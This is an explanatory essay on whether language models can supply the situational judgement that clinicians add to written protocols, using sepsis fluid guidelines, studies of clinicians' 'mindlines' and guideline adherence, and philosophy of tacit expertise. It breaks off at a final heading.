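# Can language models supply the judgement clinicians add to written protocols?

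## What written protocols leave to the clinician

Clinicians treat many conditions using written guidelines and protocols. A guideline is a published set of recommendations for a condition, which its writers expect clinicians to apply with discretion. A protocol gives tighter, step-by-step local instructions for a defined situation, such as what an emergency department does in the first three hours when a patient may have sepsis. Neither fits every patient, so clinicians also have to use situational judgement, which means deciding whether the document applies to the patient, what is missing from it, what to do instead and when to ask for help.

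Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now quote guidelines to doctors. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) names OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Healthcare among the services built to cite authoritative documents. Supplying the judgement clinicians add is harder than quoting, and whether a model can do it depends on what that judgement consists of. One much-debated recommendation, on fluid for sepsis, shows most of what clinicians add.

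### Where the gaps come from

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure set off by an infection. The best-known international guideline for it comes from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, and a panel of 69 people from 23 countries wrote the 2026 edition. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence on each question from high to very low, drafted a statement, and kept it only if at least 80% of the eligible members agreed (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*). "We recommend" marks a strong recommendation, which most if not all patients in the situation should get. "We suggest" marks a conditional recommendation, which means that most patients would want the treatment but a substantial proportion would not, and the clinician should weigh the circumstances.

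The fluid recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. For patients in septic shock, or whose tissues are getting too little blood, the panel suggests at least 30 ml of crystalloid (an intravenous salt solution) per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. The figure of 30 comes from observational studies, and nobody has run a prospective trial comparing different starting volumes. In its remarks, the panel also advises clinicians to consider the individual patient, reassess often, and adjust the weight used in the calculation if the patient is obese.

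A year earlier, *European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) 2025 clinical practice guideline* (Mekontso Dessap, AlShamsi and colleagues, 2025) suggested *up to* 30 ml/kg of fluid, on very low certainty evidence. This makes 30 ml/kg the maximum in that guideline and the minimum in Prescott and colleagues', so read literally, only exactly 30 ml/kg satisfies both. ESICM backs both guidelines, and they share at least four authors. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge the difference and defend their minimum, arguing that most patients with low blood pressure from sepsis benefit from 30 ml/kg or more and that harms generally appear at far larger volumes, such as above 50 ml/kg.

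Protocols often leave a decision to the clinician because evidence is missing. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) states that the evidence is insufficient on some questions, and on a few it reports what its panelists do in their own practice. For methylene blue, a last-resort drug for shock, it gives no instruction and reports that 69% of panelists never or almost never use it, 23% sometimes do, and 6% usually do.

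Other gaps come from the format of guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid argue that because people write guidelines for people, the decision trees have to stay simple, and simple trees cope badly with rare circumstances or the need to undo an earlier step. They cite a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure whose feet were swollen as a side effect of diltiazem, one of her heart drugs. She was taking a diuretic for the swelling, and the diuretic had worsened her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and cut the diuretic. OpenEvidence, answering from the guidelines, recommended increasing the diuretic. Kaul and Khurshid picked this single case to make their point, but it does show a problem that a decision tree can't handle if it has no way to undo an earlier step.

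Guideline writers also leave out things they assume their readers know. Engineers and doctors at Color Health, a company that builds software for planning cancer tests, report finding unstated assumptions, contradictions, ambiguities and gaps when they turned guidelines into formal logic (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025, *Expertise Is What We Want*). They also hold that virtually no patient fits a guideline's structure perfectly. They had a product to justify, but the sepsis guideline does contain unstated assumptions. For example, a reader can act on the phrase "sepsis-induced hypoperfusion" only if they can already recognise the state.

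Guidelines also go out of date. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical update cycle at more than two years. American cancer guidelines have the opposite problem of changing often. Al-Dajani and colleagues count over 200 updates in a single year across nearly 90 documents, and hospitals adopt the updates at different speeds.

Recommendations tend to become stricter when guidelines are turned into local protocols. Medicare, the American public insurer, has hospitals report their sepsis care under a measure called SEP-1, which sets 30 ml/kg of fluid as the default. Hospitals soon asked about patients with heart failure or failed kidneys. The Quality Reporting Center (2015), which answers questions about the measure, replied that SEP-1 made no exception for them, but also that it was "not a mandate for care" and that physicians should use their best judgement. A doctor could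 therefore give the right treatment and still fail the measure. Since January 2022, according to ICD10monitor's *Important Update*, a smaller volume meets the measure if the clinician documents a reason. Later guidance from the Quality Reporting Center (2024) lists heart failure, renal failure and concern about fluid overload among the acceptable reasons, but the clinician still has to choose the smaller volume. Sepsis Alliance, a patient group, defends the measure on the ground that it requires an explanation for giving less, not the full volume for everyone.

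### An invented patient

In an invented example, a hospital's sepsis protocol requires 30 ml of crystalloid per kilogram within three hours, which is 2,100 ml for a 70 kg patient. This patient has heart failure and kidney failure, passes almost no urine, and has dialysis three times a week to remove excess water from her blood. Tonight she has a fever, low blood pressure and high lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen). But she is sitting up and talking in full sentences, her hands are warm, and she looks better than these measurements would lead a clinician to expect. She tells the nurse that she wants to avoid intensive care.

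The protocol settles one number. It does not settle:

- whether she has sepsis at all. By Prescott and colleagues' figures, some 10–30% of patients first treated for sepsis turn out to have something non-infectious or non-bacterial;
- whether her blood pressure is low *for her*, which takes someone who knows what it usually is;
- which weight to use. If 3 of her 70 kg are water she has retained since her last dialysis, the order falls to 2,010 ml, so this one hardly matters;
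- whether to give the full volume, a smaller one or none, and in what portions;
- what to check between portions, and which finding should stop the infusion;
- what to do instead if she gets less. The usual answer is a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels and raises the pressure, and that may mean the kind of closely monitored bed she hopes to avoid;
- how to get the fluid out again if her lungs fill, and whether the dialysis unit can take her tonight;
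- what she means by avoiding intensive care: a day on a vasopressor, or weeks on a ventilator;
- whom to call, and how soon.

### What a language model learns from, and what it receives

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which small piece of text is likely to come next. It produces an answer by repeating that step. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, then adjust it with sample answers and human ratings until its replies are useful.

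Kaul and Khurshid tabulated the training material that developers of medical models have described since 2023. It includes web pages, exam-style questions, journal articles, trial reports and guidelines, and in many cases the notes and scans of real patients. They found no treatment outcomes, meaning records of what doctors did to a patient paired with what happened next, in the training material described for any large model. Only some much smaller models train on those records, and they work on sequences of coded medical events instead of language. A doctor in residency, by contrast, watches treatments succeed and fail for years. This difference is real but easy to overstate, because the table depends on what developers chose to disclose. Kaul and Khurshid also point out that a doctor never sees how the same patient would have fared on the other treatment, which limits what experience can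 teach.

In a clinic, the model works from the notes, test results, typed questions and sometimes images or recorded speech that staff or software give it. The system that Al-Dajani and colleagues built is a fair example. It gathers the structured fields of the health record, the visit notes and any PDF files. A language model then answers a list of questions about the patient with "yes", "no" or "unknown", citing the sentences it relied on. For the invented patient, it would answer "yes" to "Is she on dialysis?" but "unknown" to "Are her hands warm?" unless somebody had written that down.

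### Four sources of the added judgement

Some of what a clinician adds at this bedside is knowledge written down elsewhere. The protocol doesn't cover dialysis, but the review *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit* does. It reports that no prospective study has looked specifically at fluid resuscitation in these patients, and that in a secondary analysis of a trial of 1,341 people with septic shock, the dialysis patients' outcomes did not depend on how much fluid they got. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* reviews many studies in which patients with heart or kidney failure had no more complications after the full 30 ml/kg than other patients did. Prescott and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis in which patients who did not receive that volume died more often, including those with heart or kidney failure.

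Many doctors give less fluid in heart failure anyway. *An Evaluation of the Use of Aggressive Fluid Resuscitation* cites a survey in which 89% of physicians consistently used 30 ml/kg when the heart was normal, while 39% gave less in heart failure. *A past medical history of heart failure* (Franco Palacios, Thompson and Gorostiaga, 2019) found that such a history roughly doubled the odds of getting less fluid among 181 intensive care patients. So halving her dose because she has heart failure may be a habit. A justified departure, meaning a deliberate deviation from the protocol for a reason that holds for this patient, needs more than the diagnosis. The literature doesn't establish that the full dose is safe for her either, because in most of these studies doctors had already chosen who got less, presumably with reasons. Training on text prepares a language model better for this part of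 clinical judgement than for others, and the test is whether it brings up this material unprompted, connects it to the patient and gives it the right weight.

Unrecorded information consists of facts that a clinician on the spot can perceive or learn but that are missing from the notes or data a model receives, such as a patient's warm hands, her usual blood pressure, or a dialysis session she cut short on Tuesday. Once a nurse types these facts in, the model has them. Until then, the difficulty is whether the model's answer flags the missing fact and includes a request for it, or proceeds as though the record were complete.

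Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot, or do not, put fully into words. An experienced nurse looks at the woman from the doorway and judges that she is not about to collapse, but might struggle to explain why. Some of what the nurse checks for is already written down. Prescott and colleagues list mottled skin, an ashen look and altered mentation among the signs of unstable shock, but leave the judgement to physical examination. Philosophers disagree about whether a long enough list would capture everything the nurse knows. For a language model, the important question is whether it can learn the skill from text, which preserves what clinicians wrote and much less of what they did, or can reach equally good decisions another way.

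Finally, someone has to make a choice about values or risk. Suppose the larger volume makes it more likely that she ends up on a ventilator, and the smaller one makes lasting organ damage more likely. Better studies would make both probabilities more precise, but they wouldn't settle which risk she should take. The SCCM list recommends that clinicians discuss goals of care with patients or families and suggests doing so within 72 hours, but the fluid decision falls within three. She may also refuse the fluid, which ICD10monitor notes would exclude the case from SEP-1. A model could perhaps predict what patients like her tend to choose, but that would not give it or its operator the right to choose for her. It matters whether the model's answer presents the choice to someone or hides it by giving only a confident figure in millilitres.

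Clinicians can draw on all four of these in a single decision. A clinician might order 1,000 ml because of a review article, a remark from the patient's daughter, how the patient looks and what she wants, and the record would look the same if the clinician had ordered it out of habit.

### Advising, acting under review, acting alone

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, alerts or checks, and it predates language models. Prescott and colleagues cite a trial with 60,055 patients in which hospitals introduced an electronic sepsis alert along with staff training and feedback. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell (adjusted risk ratio 0.85), but the trial tested the whole package, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the alert alone. The software computed a simple score, and nurses and physicians assessed the patient once the alert fired.

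A language model can take on more than that, depending on the arrangement. When it advises, it might flag that 2,100 ml could be risky for a dialysis patient, and the doctor decides and writes the order. When it acts under review, it drafts the order itself, say 1,000 ml in portions of 250, and a supervising clinician reviews the draft and can sign, change or stop it. When it acts alone, its order goes straight to the pump and nobody reviews it until afterwards.

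A model could give word for word the same recommendation to a doctor taking advice and to a reviewer signing orders. The doctor has probably just examined the patient and could have noticed that her hands are warm, while the reviewer may be on another floor, looking at the same record the model had.

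## How clinicians fill the gaps in practice

A doctor treating the invented dialysis patient may well not have the sepsis protocol open at the bedside. For *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed “mindlines?”*, Gabbay and le May (2004) observed doctors and nurses in English general practice for two years and never saw anyone read a guideline to decide what to do for a patient. Clinicians did sometimes point to a laminated guideline on the wall to explain something to a patient or to the researchers.

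### Mindlines

The researchers did most of their observation in one rural teaching practice, which they call Lawndale. They studied all nine doctors, the three nurses and the phlebotomist, who takes blood samples. They sat in on ten of the doctors' consulting sessions, six sets of home visits and four nurse-led clinics. Afterwards, they often briefly asked the clinicians why they had acted as they did. They also went to practice meetings and spent time in the coffee room. They sorted statements from their notes into themes, using about 500 sticky notes, and checked the resulting account against a second practice in a northern inner city.

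Gabbay and le May found that clinicians relied on "mindlines", their term for internalised, largely tacit guidelines that colleagues reinforce in one another. Clinicians build them from training, experience, brief reading, and conversations with colleagues, patients and drug company representatives. The researchers never saw a clinician follow the textbook steps of evidence-based medicine, which are to find the research on a question, appraise it and apply it. Written guidelines still had some influence. One partner said he leafed through each new one that looked authoritative, to reassure himself that nothing major in his practice needed changing. If something did, he talked to colleagues before changing it. The nurses looked up a guideline when a problem was unfamiliar and rarely opened it again.

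Lawndale wrote its own protocols in much the same way. The doctor who drafted the one for heart failure started from the local hospital's guidelines because she trusted the cardiologist whose team had produced them. She then drew on two published guidelines and her own current practice. Her colleagues debated whether the draft was workable, how it fitted their patients and routines, whether the computer system would help or hinder them in recording it, and whether it might bring in more money as well as improve care. They rarely questioned the science. Some had assumed that she had used the national framework for heart disease, and they weren't worried to learn that she hadn't. A local protocol like this is partly a written-down mindline, so a doctor who departs from it may be setting their own judgement against a colleague's.

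Gabbay and le May chose two highly regarded practices, and they say they know of others where doctors look things up more, or where colleagues hardly talk. The fieldwork is also over twenty years old, and it has since become much easier to look something up during a consultation. Their conclusion that even the best clinicians can't realistically go through the full textbook process is well supported for the practices they watched, but it doesn't show whether the mindlines were any good.

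Wieringa and Greenhalgh (2015), in *10 years of mindlines*, collected 340 publications that used the term "mindlines" or cited the original article. They confirmed that 195 never used the word, and some of those that did took it to mean little more than asking a colleague. Gabbay and le May's later book made the idea looser. *How Knowledge Is Constructed and Exchanged in Virtual Communities of Physicians* quotes a GP from that book who describes mindlines as "diffuse, often bending sets of influences" whose effect varies from day to day. If that GP is right, it would be hard to write down a clinician's mindlines well enough to compare a model's answer with them, though whether this is possible in principle is a question for the philosophy of skill.

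### Recognising the pattern and checking the fit

Researchers can learn more about clinicians' reasoning by asking them to think aloud. Barken, Thygesen and Söderhamn (2017), in *Advancing beyond the system*, did this at a Norwegian centre where nurses remotely monitored people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a progressive lung disease. Each day the patients sent in their oxygen level, heart rate and answers to a short questionnaire from home, and software assigned each patient a green, yellow or red code. For example, a rise in heart rate of more than ten beats a minute, or an answer of "worse" to a question about breathing, turned the code yellow. Three of the centre's seven nurses took part, and the researchers observed about 60 consultations.

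The nurses started from the colour and then looked through the patient's history, other diseases and earlier nursing notes. They used these to work out how the patient usually was, compared the day's readings with that, and reached what the researchers call a pre-decision. If the patient seemed to be getting worse, the nurse made a video call, asked more questions, such as how much more mucus there was and what colour it was, and made the final decision with the patient. The nurses found that the alerts were often inaccurate, and they frequently overrode them.

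Some of what the nurses added was already in the notes, which the colour-coding software did not use but a language model could read. The rest came from the video call. The nurses also spent less time on patients coded green, so the software influenced where they applied their judgement even though they didn't trust it. Patients wrongly coded green would presumably have been harder for them to catch than those wrongly coded red.

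Checking whether a protocol fits is easier when the clinician knows which patients its writers left out. In *Using clinical practice guidelines to manage dengue*, Wharton-Smith, Green and colleagues (2019) held six focus groups with 54 doctors at a large Malaysian hospital and interviewed another 14 individually. Dengue is a viral infection treated mainly by giving the right amount of fluid. All the doctors knew the guidelines from the World Health Organization and the Malaysian health ministry, but they said these gave too little detail on elderly patients, pregnant women, and people with heart disease or kidney failure. Even for ordinary cases, the doctors described a "clinical approach" that drew on instinct, experience and reassessing the patient.

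That approach can also lead to confident disagreement. One group recalled trusting their clinical instinct and giving fluids for dengue shock to a patient who had had a fever for only a day or two. Colleagues in another department argued that he had septic shock, which would have called for antibiotics, because he had apparently been around rats. The doctor who told the story did not say who was right.

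In general practice, each guideline may fit the patient, but following them all can cause problems. *General practitioner strategies for managing patients with multimorbidity* (Damarell, Morgan and Tieman, 2020) combined 33 qualitative studies from 14 countries, covering 593 GPs who looked after people with several long-term diseases. The GPs said that following each single-disease guideline gave them security against uncertainty or a penalty, but that the combination could harm the patient. They said they dealt with this by relying on what they had learned about the patient over the years, including what the patient wanted from life and how much treatment he or she could manage. Much of this information is unrecorded and takes a long relationship to collect. The synthesis rests on GPs' descriptions of their own work, so it is better evidence of what they value than of what they do.

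Cancer specialists seem to use guidelines as a check on a plan they have already formed. Bierbaum, Rapport and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical practice guideline adherence in oncology*, interviewed 33 specialists at seven Sydney hospitals. Twenty-five said guidelines do not or cannot cover all the complexities of patients, and 24 said guidelines were a reassuring framework for checking their treatment plans. According to the published interview codes, 21 said both. Ten also complained that the trials behind the guidelines had enrolled patients unlike their own.

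### Adapting the protocol, or working around it

Local adaptation does not always add judgement. The Malaysian doctors sometimes used "guidelines" to mean fixed fluid regimes that hospitals in their earlier posts had applied to everyone. One doctor recalled estimating the daily amount, usually four to six pints, from the patient's size. Another remembered a hospital where nearly every patient started at the same rate, stepped down on the same schedule and had blood taken every six hours, however well they were. These local regimes were cruder than the national and international guidelines, which called for fluid tailored to the patient's vital signs and actual weight, and so required more frequent assessment and more work. None of the doctors reported any unease about the fixed regimes while they were using them, and they saw the limitations only later.

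Wharton-Smith and colleagues also noticed that following an algorithm could be embarrassing, particularly for junior doctors, because it might suggest that they could not make their own judgements. One second-year trainee remarked that anybody can learn the steps for an exam. So a doctor may depart from a protocol partly to demonstrate their own judgement, a motive unrelated to the patient.

In the 1990s, the sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg took a more favourable view of adjustment. In their account, which they called "local universality", a protocol can work across many hospitals only because the staff in each one keep fitting it to their own patients, equipment and routines. On this view, if a hospital stopped its staff from making any adjustments, the protocol might stop working there.

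Telephone triage shows what staff do when software doesn't allow this kind of flexibility. In a trial in general practices, nurses spoke to patients who had asked for a same-day appointment and used decision software to help decide what care each needed. *Implementing telephone triage in general practice*, the trial's process evaluation, reports that some nurses new to triage found the software a useful training tool. More experienced nurses chose not to use it, or ignored the actions it suggested, because they judged it unsuitable for daytime general practice. One of them gave the example of a caller who wants someone to look at a mole, which the software didn't cover. Relying on their own judgement was reasonable in such cases. Ignoring the software on problems it did cover is harder to justify, and the nurses' general view that it was unsuitable doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

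Telephone nurses who use the same decision software still make different decisions. In *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses*, O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues (2007) set out to test whether nurses' attitudes to risk explained this variation at NHS 24, Scotland's national telephone service.

### Asking colleagues

Twelve of the 33 Sydney cancer specialists said they justify changes to guideline treatment through peer review or at a team meeting, and record the changes in the patient's notes and in letters to the GP and the patient. Of the practices in these studies, this comes closest to having someone else check a change before it reaches the patient.

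Other consultations are less of a check. *Ways to improve guideline adherence in the emergency department*, an interview study on head injuries, reports that nine participants had disregarded a guideline because a superior recommended doing so. Wieringa and Greenhalgh quote a German doctor who sometimes tells his colleague that something is wrong with a patient, without being able to say what. He values these exchanges and says the two of them nearly always agree. Their agreement is weak evidence if they have spent years shaping each other's mindlines, though a second doctor who has also met the patient might still catch an obvious mistake.

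Sometimes there is no guideline and colleagues settle on a default. In *Obligated To Say "Yes"*, Stefanko, Trenga-Schein and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 emergency physicians, mostly in Oregon, about patients who would probably die regardless of treatment. Eight worked at community hospitals that transfer such patients, and eight at the large referral centre that receives them. The community physicians almost always chose to transfer, and the centre almost always accepted.

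They had clinical reasons for this. It is hard to judge over the telephone whether an injury is survivable, and a doctor alone in a small hospital has no specialist to ask. They also had non-clinical reasons. Physicians at the centre felt an obligation to hospitals with fewer resources, and one pointed out that a doctor who hears "no" will send the next patient somewhere else. Families' wishes carried great weight, sometimes more than the patient's own written instructions. In Oregon these may include a POLST, a set of medical orders recording which life-sustaining treatments a patient should get. One physician described a woman with Parkinson's disease who had choked. A man who had tried to revive her asked for everything possible, and the team "basically threw out the POLST form". Another physician said that the doctor has to ignore the form because the relative at the bedside is the one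 who will sue.

Not all of this is clinical skill that a model has to match. Better survival predictions would help with the first set of reasons, but not with the referral network or the fear of a lawsuit. A model trained to imitate these physicians' decisions would learn to transfer nearly everyone, without separating the good reasons from the bad. Thirteen of the 16 physicians favoured statewide guidelines for these transfers, although many warned against making them too prescriptive.

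### What ends up in the record

Records can make a decision look more rule-bound than it was. A second paper from the telephone-triage trial, *The effect of nurses’ preparedness and nurse practitioner status on triage call*, explains that nurses had to open the software for every consultation but did not have to follow its advice. A log showing that a nurse had opened the program would therefore not show whether she had used its advice. Doctors who give less fluid than the American sepsis measure's default also have some incentive to record a reason that satisfies the measure, whether or not it was their actual reason.

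Clinicians can also report making assessments that their records don't show. *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals’ response* compares records with a survey of staff who deal with suspected child abuse. Their guideline asks them to assess the risk to the child from a list of risk factors and protective factors. All 49 survey respondents said they did this, but the records almost never showed it. Either the professionals made the assessment without writing it down, or they gave the researchers the answer that sounded right. The records and the survey alone can't establish which explanation is correct, and this is a problem when a model is trained on clinicians' notes to learn how they make decisions.

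### The reasons clinicians give

The largest set of stated reasons for departing from guidelines comes from a survey on chronic spontaneous urticaria, which causes hives or swelling for more than six weeks. *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria* (Kolkhir, Pogorelov and colleagues, 2018) reports 1,140 completed questionnaires from 99 countries, mostly from allergists. Of the respondents, 88 followed no guideline and 251 deviated from the one they followed. These 339 physicians could choose more than one reason.

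| Reason for not following or deviating | Physicians | Share of the 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies more on own clinical experience | 149 | 43.9% |
| Guideline's approach is too simple for the disease | 101 | 29.8% |
| Some recommendations can't be carried out in the country | 69 | 20.3% |
| Some recommendations are unclear | 36 | 10.6% |
| Disagrees with the recommendations or conclusions | 32 | 9.4% |
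| Guidelines are not revised often enough | 28 | 8.2% |
| Guidelines differ from one another | 13 | 3.8% |
| Bad experience with following the guideline | 11 | 3.2% |

The top answer reveals very little about any patient. A physician who relies on experience might have noticed over many years that a certain kind of patient does badly on the recommended drug, or might have got used to an older one. Only 11 physicians reported a bad experience with following the guideline, so most of the 149 were probably not relying on experience of seeing it fail. Deviation was also more common among physicians with over 19 years in practice (49.4%) than among others (39.9%), which is consistent with either explanation.

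The response rate was 3.5%, and people who answer a survey about guidelines may care about them more than most. The 43.9% also applies only to those who departed from a guideline or had none. As a share of everyone who replied, it comes to about 13%.

*Perceived barriers to guideline adherence* surveyed general practitioners about 16 specific recommendations. Across the 16, lack of applicability to patients averaged 25.2%, and inertia or lack of motivation averaged 16.9%. The average for applicability hides wide variation, from 11.0% to 45.9% depending on the recommendation. Perhaps more surprisingly, the figure for inertia means a fair number of doctors were willing to name habit as a reason.

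How researchers count these reasons changes how bad non-adherence looks. The child-abuse study agrees with a 2016 review by Arts and colleagues that professionals can have valid reasons for not following a guideline. After correcting for intentional non-adherence, the study found high adherence both with and without the support tool, and higher than expected from earlier research that made no such correction. A raw count of departures therefore overstates the number of mistakes, but the size of the overstatement depends on who decides which reasons are valid.

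### Erratic, unwitting and intelligent non-adherence

Research on how people take prescribed medicines has useful names for the different ways of not following instructions. Lauzier, Adhikari and colleagues (2017), in *Protocol adherence for continuously titrated interventions in randomized trials*, list them as erratic, unwitting and intelligent non-adherence. They carry over easily to clinicians. Suppose the dialysis patient got 1,000 ml of fluid instead of 2,100:

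- If the staff meant to give the full amount, but the first bag ran out during a busy hour and nobody hung the next, the non-adherence was erratic.
- If the doctor had just joined the hospital and didn't know about the protocol, it was unwitting.
- If the doctor knew the protocol and chose the smaller volume because of the patient's kidneys, it was intelligent.

"Intelligent" here means deliberate, and a deliberate choice can still be wrong, so not every case of it is a justified departure.

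Reviews of practice include examples of the last two. *Clinicians' and Patients' Experiences and Perceptions on the Prevention and Management*, which covers infections after surgery, describes staff who set aside guidelines they thought outdated or too vague, and many others who did not know which guideline to follow. *Healthcare providers' adherence to breast cancer guidelines in Europe* describes a setting where doctors routinely used guideline-based decision software, which should have made ignorance of the guideline rare. The doctors who still departed from it did so knowingly, mainly where scientific evidence was lacking, for instance in decisions before surgery for elderly patients.

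We can't learn from the interviews or surveys how many departures were good, because the person explaining a departure is usually the person who made it. Someone else has to judge the decision or compare what happened to the patients. Lauzier and colleagues report one attempt to have others judge the decisions, from a trial that assigned 118 patients with shock to a higher or lower blood pressure target. Staff adjusted a vasopressor to keep each patient in range. The researchers flagged a possible deviation when the pressure stayed out of range for more than four hours without a consistent dose adjustment, and a committee reviewed each case against criteria set in advance.

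The committee looked at 94 events and found a clinical justification for 19. It could find no justifiable reason for the other 75, or 80%. This was a research protocol with a four-hour limit that the researchers admit was arbitrary, and a nurse may have had a good reason that never reached the committee. Even so, the share of unjustified deviations is much higher than clinicians' own explanations would suggest. Blood pressures were also more often above the target than below it, even in the group with the higher target. Lauzier and colleagues suspect that staff worried more about low blood pressure than about the doses needed to avoid it, and that generous use of the drug had become part of ordinary practice.

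Errors in mindlines can be hard for clinicians to notice when the whole unit shares them. Wieringa and Greenhalgh describe a study of why clinicians in Tanzania diagnosed malaria too often. Instead of following the national guidelines for fever, the clinicians relied on three shared beliefs: that malaria is easier to diagnose than the alternatives, that it is a more acceptable diagnosis, and that missing it is indefensible. They held these beliefs during training and throughout their careers. Asking a colleague would not have helped much, since the colleague probably believed the same things.

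## Whether expert judgement can be put into words

The Tanzanian clinicians' beliefs about malaria were easy to state once a researcher had identified them. Other parts of a clinician's judgement are harder to state, and philosophers and sociologists have argued for decades about whether anyone could state all of it. If some of it can't be put into words, a program that learns from text might never acquire it.

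### Knowing more than we can tell

The debate usually starts with Michael Polanyi, a chemist with a medical degree who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of riding a bicycle. He knows how to do it but can't tell anyone how he keeps his balance.

Polanyi's explanation depends on two kinds of awareness. A nurse attends to how ill a patient is by relying on the patient's colour, posture and breathing. He calls her awareness of the illness focal and her awareness of those details subsidiary. She can describe what she attends to focally, but she may be unsure of the details she only relies on, or not know them at all. If she turns her full attention to one detail, such as the colour of the lips, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole.

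This explains why asking the nurse is unlikely to produce a complete list of cues, but someone else might still be able to draw one up. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe researchers who tried this with nurses in neonatal intensive care. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. By going through specific incidents with them, the researchers identified a range of cues, some of them not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme for new staff. At least part of this tacit knowledge could therefore be written down, although it took a special interview method. Kahneman and Klein don't report whether nurses who learned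 from the programme became as good as those who had supplied the cues.

### From novice to expert

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, made a stronger claim: experts mostly stop using rules. Their model, best known from their book *Mind over Machine* (1986), has five stages, which can be illustrated with the sepsis protocol:

- A novice applies rules that require no experience, such as multiplying the patient's weight by 30 ml.
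- An advanced beginner has seen enough patients to use cues that the rules don't define, such as skin that looks mottled.
- A competent doctor now notices too many cues to treat them all equally, so chooses a plan, decides which cues matter for it and feels responsible for the result.
- A proficient doctor sees at once that the patient is getting worse, but still has to work out what to do.
- An expert usually sees what to do as well, without deliberating.

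Patricia Benner, a nursing researcher, applied these stages to hospital nurses in *From Novice to Expert* (1984), drawing largely on nurses' accounts of incidents in their work. She held that experienced nurses can fall back to an earlier stage when they start caring for an unfamiliar kind of patient, so the stage describes a nurse's skill in a particular setting.

Benner's experts were nurses whom others already regarded as highly skilled, which is a weakness if we want to know how good their decisions were. Kahneman and Klein say that field researchers most often rely on peers' judgement to identify experts. They add that experienced clinicians can make better predictions than novices and still do worse than a simple formula. Benner's accounts are useful evidence of what skilled nurses experience in their work, but weaker evidence that dropping the rules improved their decisions.

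### The regress of rules

Hubert Dreyfus also argued that rules could not be enough, even in principle. He was criticising the artificial intelligence research of his day, in which programmers tried to write out intelligent behaviour as explicit instructions. Thornton (2010), in *Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping*, explains the argument using Dreyfus's example of picking a red square out of an array of coloured shapes.

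A child picking out squares may only need to be told to look at the shapes and choose, but a program needs a rule, such as counting the sides and calling the shape a square if there are four. It then needs a rule for recognising a side, perhaps by checking whether some points lie on the shortest line between two ends, and another rule for finding those points. Each rule depends on something that a further rule has to identify, so either the list never ends or at some level the rule-follower responds correctly without a rule. If that can happen at the lowest level, Dreyfus saw no reason to insist that unconscious rules guide skilled behaviour at any level.

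The same thing happens with a protocol. An instruction to give fluid in septic shock requires a rule for recognising shock, which the protocol's writers can base on a blood pressure threshold. The invented dialysis patient may need another rule, because her pressure might always be low. That rule requires one about which past readings count as usual for her, then one about whether to include readings taken just after dialysis, and eventually somebody has to look at the readings and decide.

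The argument convincingly counters the idea that a long enough protocol would remove the need for judgement. It doesn't establish which decisions must remain unwritten, because a useful rule might exist for any one of them. It also doesn't show that a human must be the one to respond without a rule. A computer carries out its lowest-level instructions without consulting further instructions, because its circuits work that way. Dreyfus's programmers had difficulty because they had to foresee everything about a situation that might matter and write instructions for it.

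### Judgement that an expert can only demonstrate

Dreyfus called responding without rules "skilled coping". He thought it involved no concepts or deliberate thought, as when a carpenter hammers nails and notices the hammer only when it breaks. Thornton accepts that general rules depend on responses to particular situations, but doesn't think those responses are mindless.

He tests Dreyfus's account against field research by Andrew Smith, Catherine Pope and colleagues on anaesthetists. During an operation, one anaesthetist combined what she knew from meeting the patient beforehand with the case notes, the monitors, her own observation and formal theory. In another case, two guidelines conflicted, and a skilled clinician had to judge which to follow. A consultant with 15 years' experience said he had felt like a fish out of water after his working environment changed.

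Thornton argues that the practical part of this skill involves concepts. Otherwise, it would be hard to see how medical knowledge and practice could inform each other, and people who already look down on tacit skill would have another reason to dismiss it. He follows the philosopher John McDowell in holding that someone can apply a concept in a particular situation without being able to explain it in general terms. Sometimes the most an expert can say is "It should be done like this!" while showing how.

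According to Thornton, an expert who can't state a rule can still give examples. This matters because software can learn from examples too.

### Learning from examples

The regress argument is about rules that somebody has to state. Language models are neural networks, and their developers don't state rules for recognising things. They show the network an example, compare its output with the desired one, slightly adjust the numbers inside the network to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. A network that has learned to pick out red squares may contain no instruction to count sides, and its developers may be unable to list the cues it uses, just as the neonatal nurses at first couldn't list theirs. So machine learning seems to escape Dreyfus's objection, because the network's response to a new case depends on the cases it has already processed.

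Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition fits this view. They adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition, in which a cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory. It must be possible in principle to say what the cues are, even if the expert can't. If that is right, a network could learn the same cues, provided they are in its data.

An experiment they describe shows how well this can work. In 1970, Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. The patients' categories had been established independently. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, estimating how much weight that clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to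 human inconsistency, since a clinician may judge the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same result.

Goldberg's formulas therefore captured useful judgement without anyone having to explain it. But the clinicians worked only from test profiles, without seeing or talking to a patient, so the formulas had access to all the information the clinicians used. A language model that receives only the notes on a patient doesn't have all the information available to the doctor who has just examined them.

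### What never reached the text

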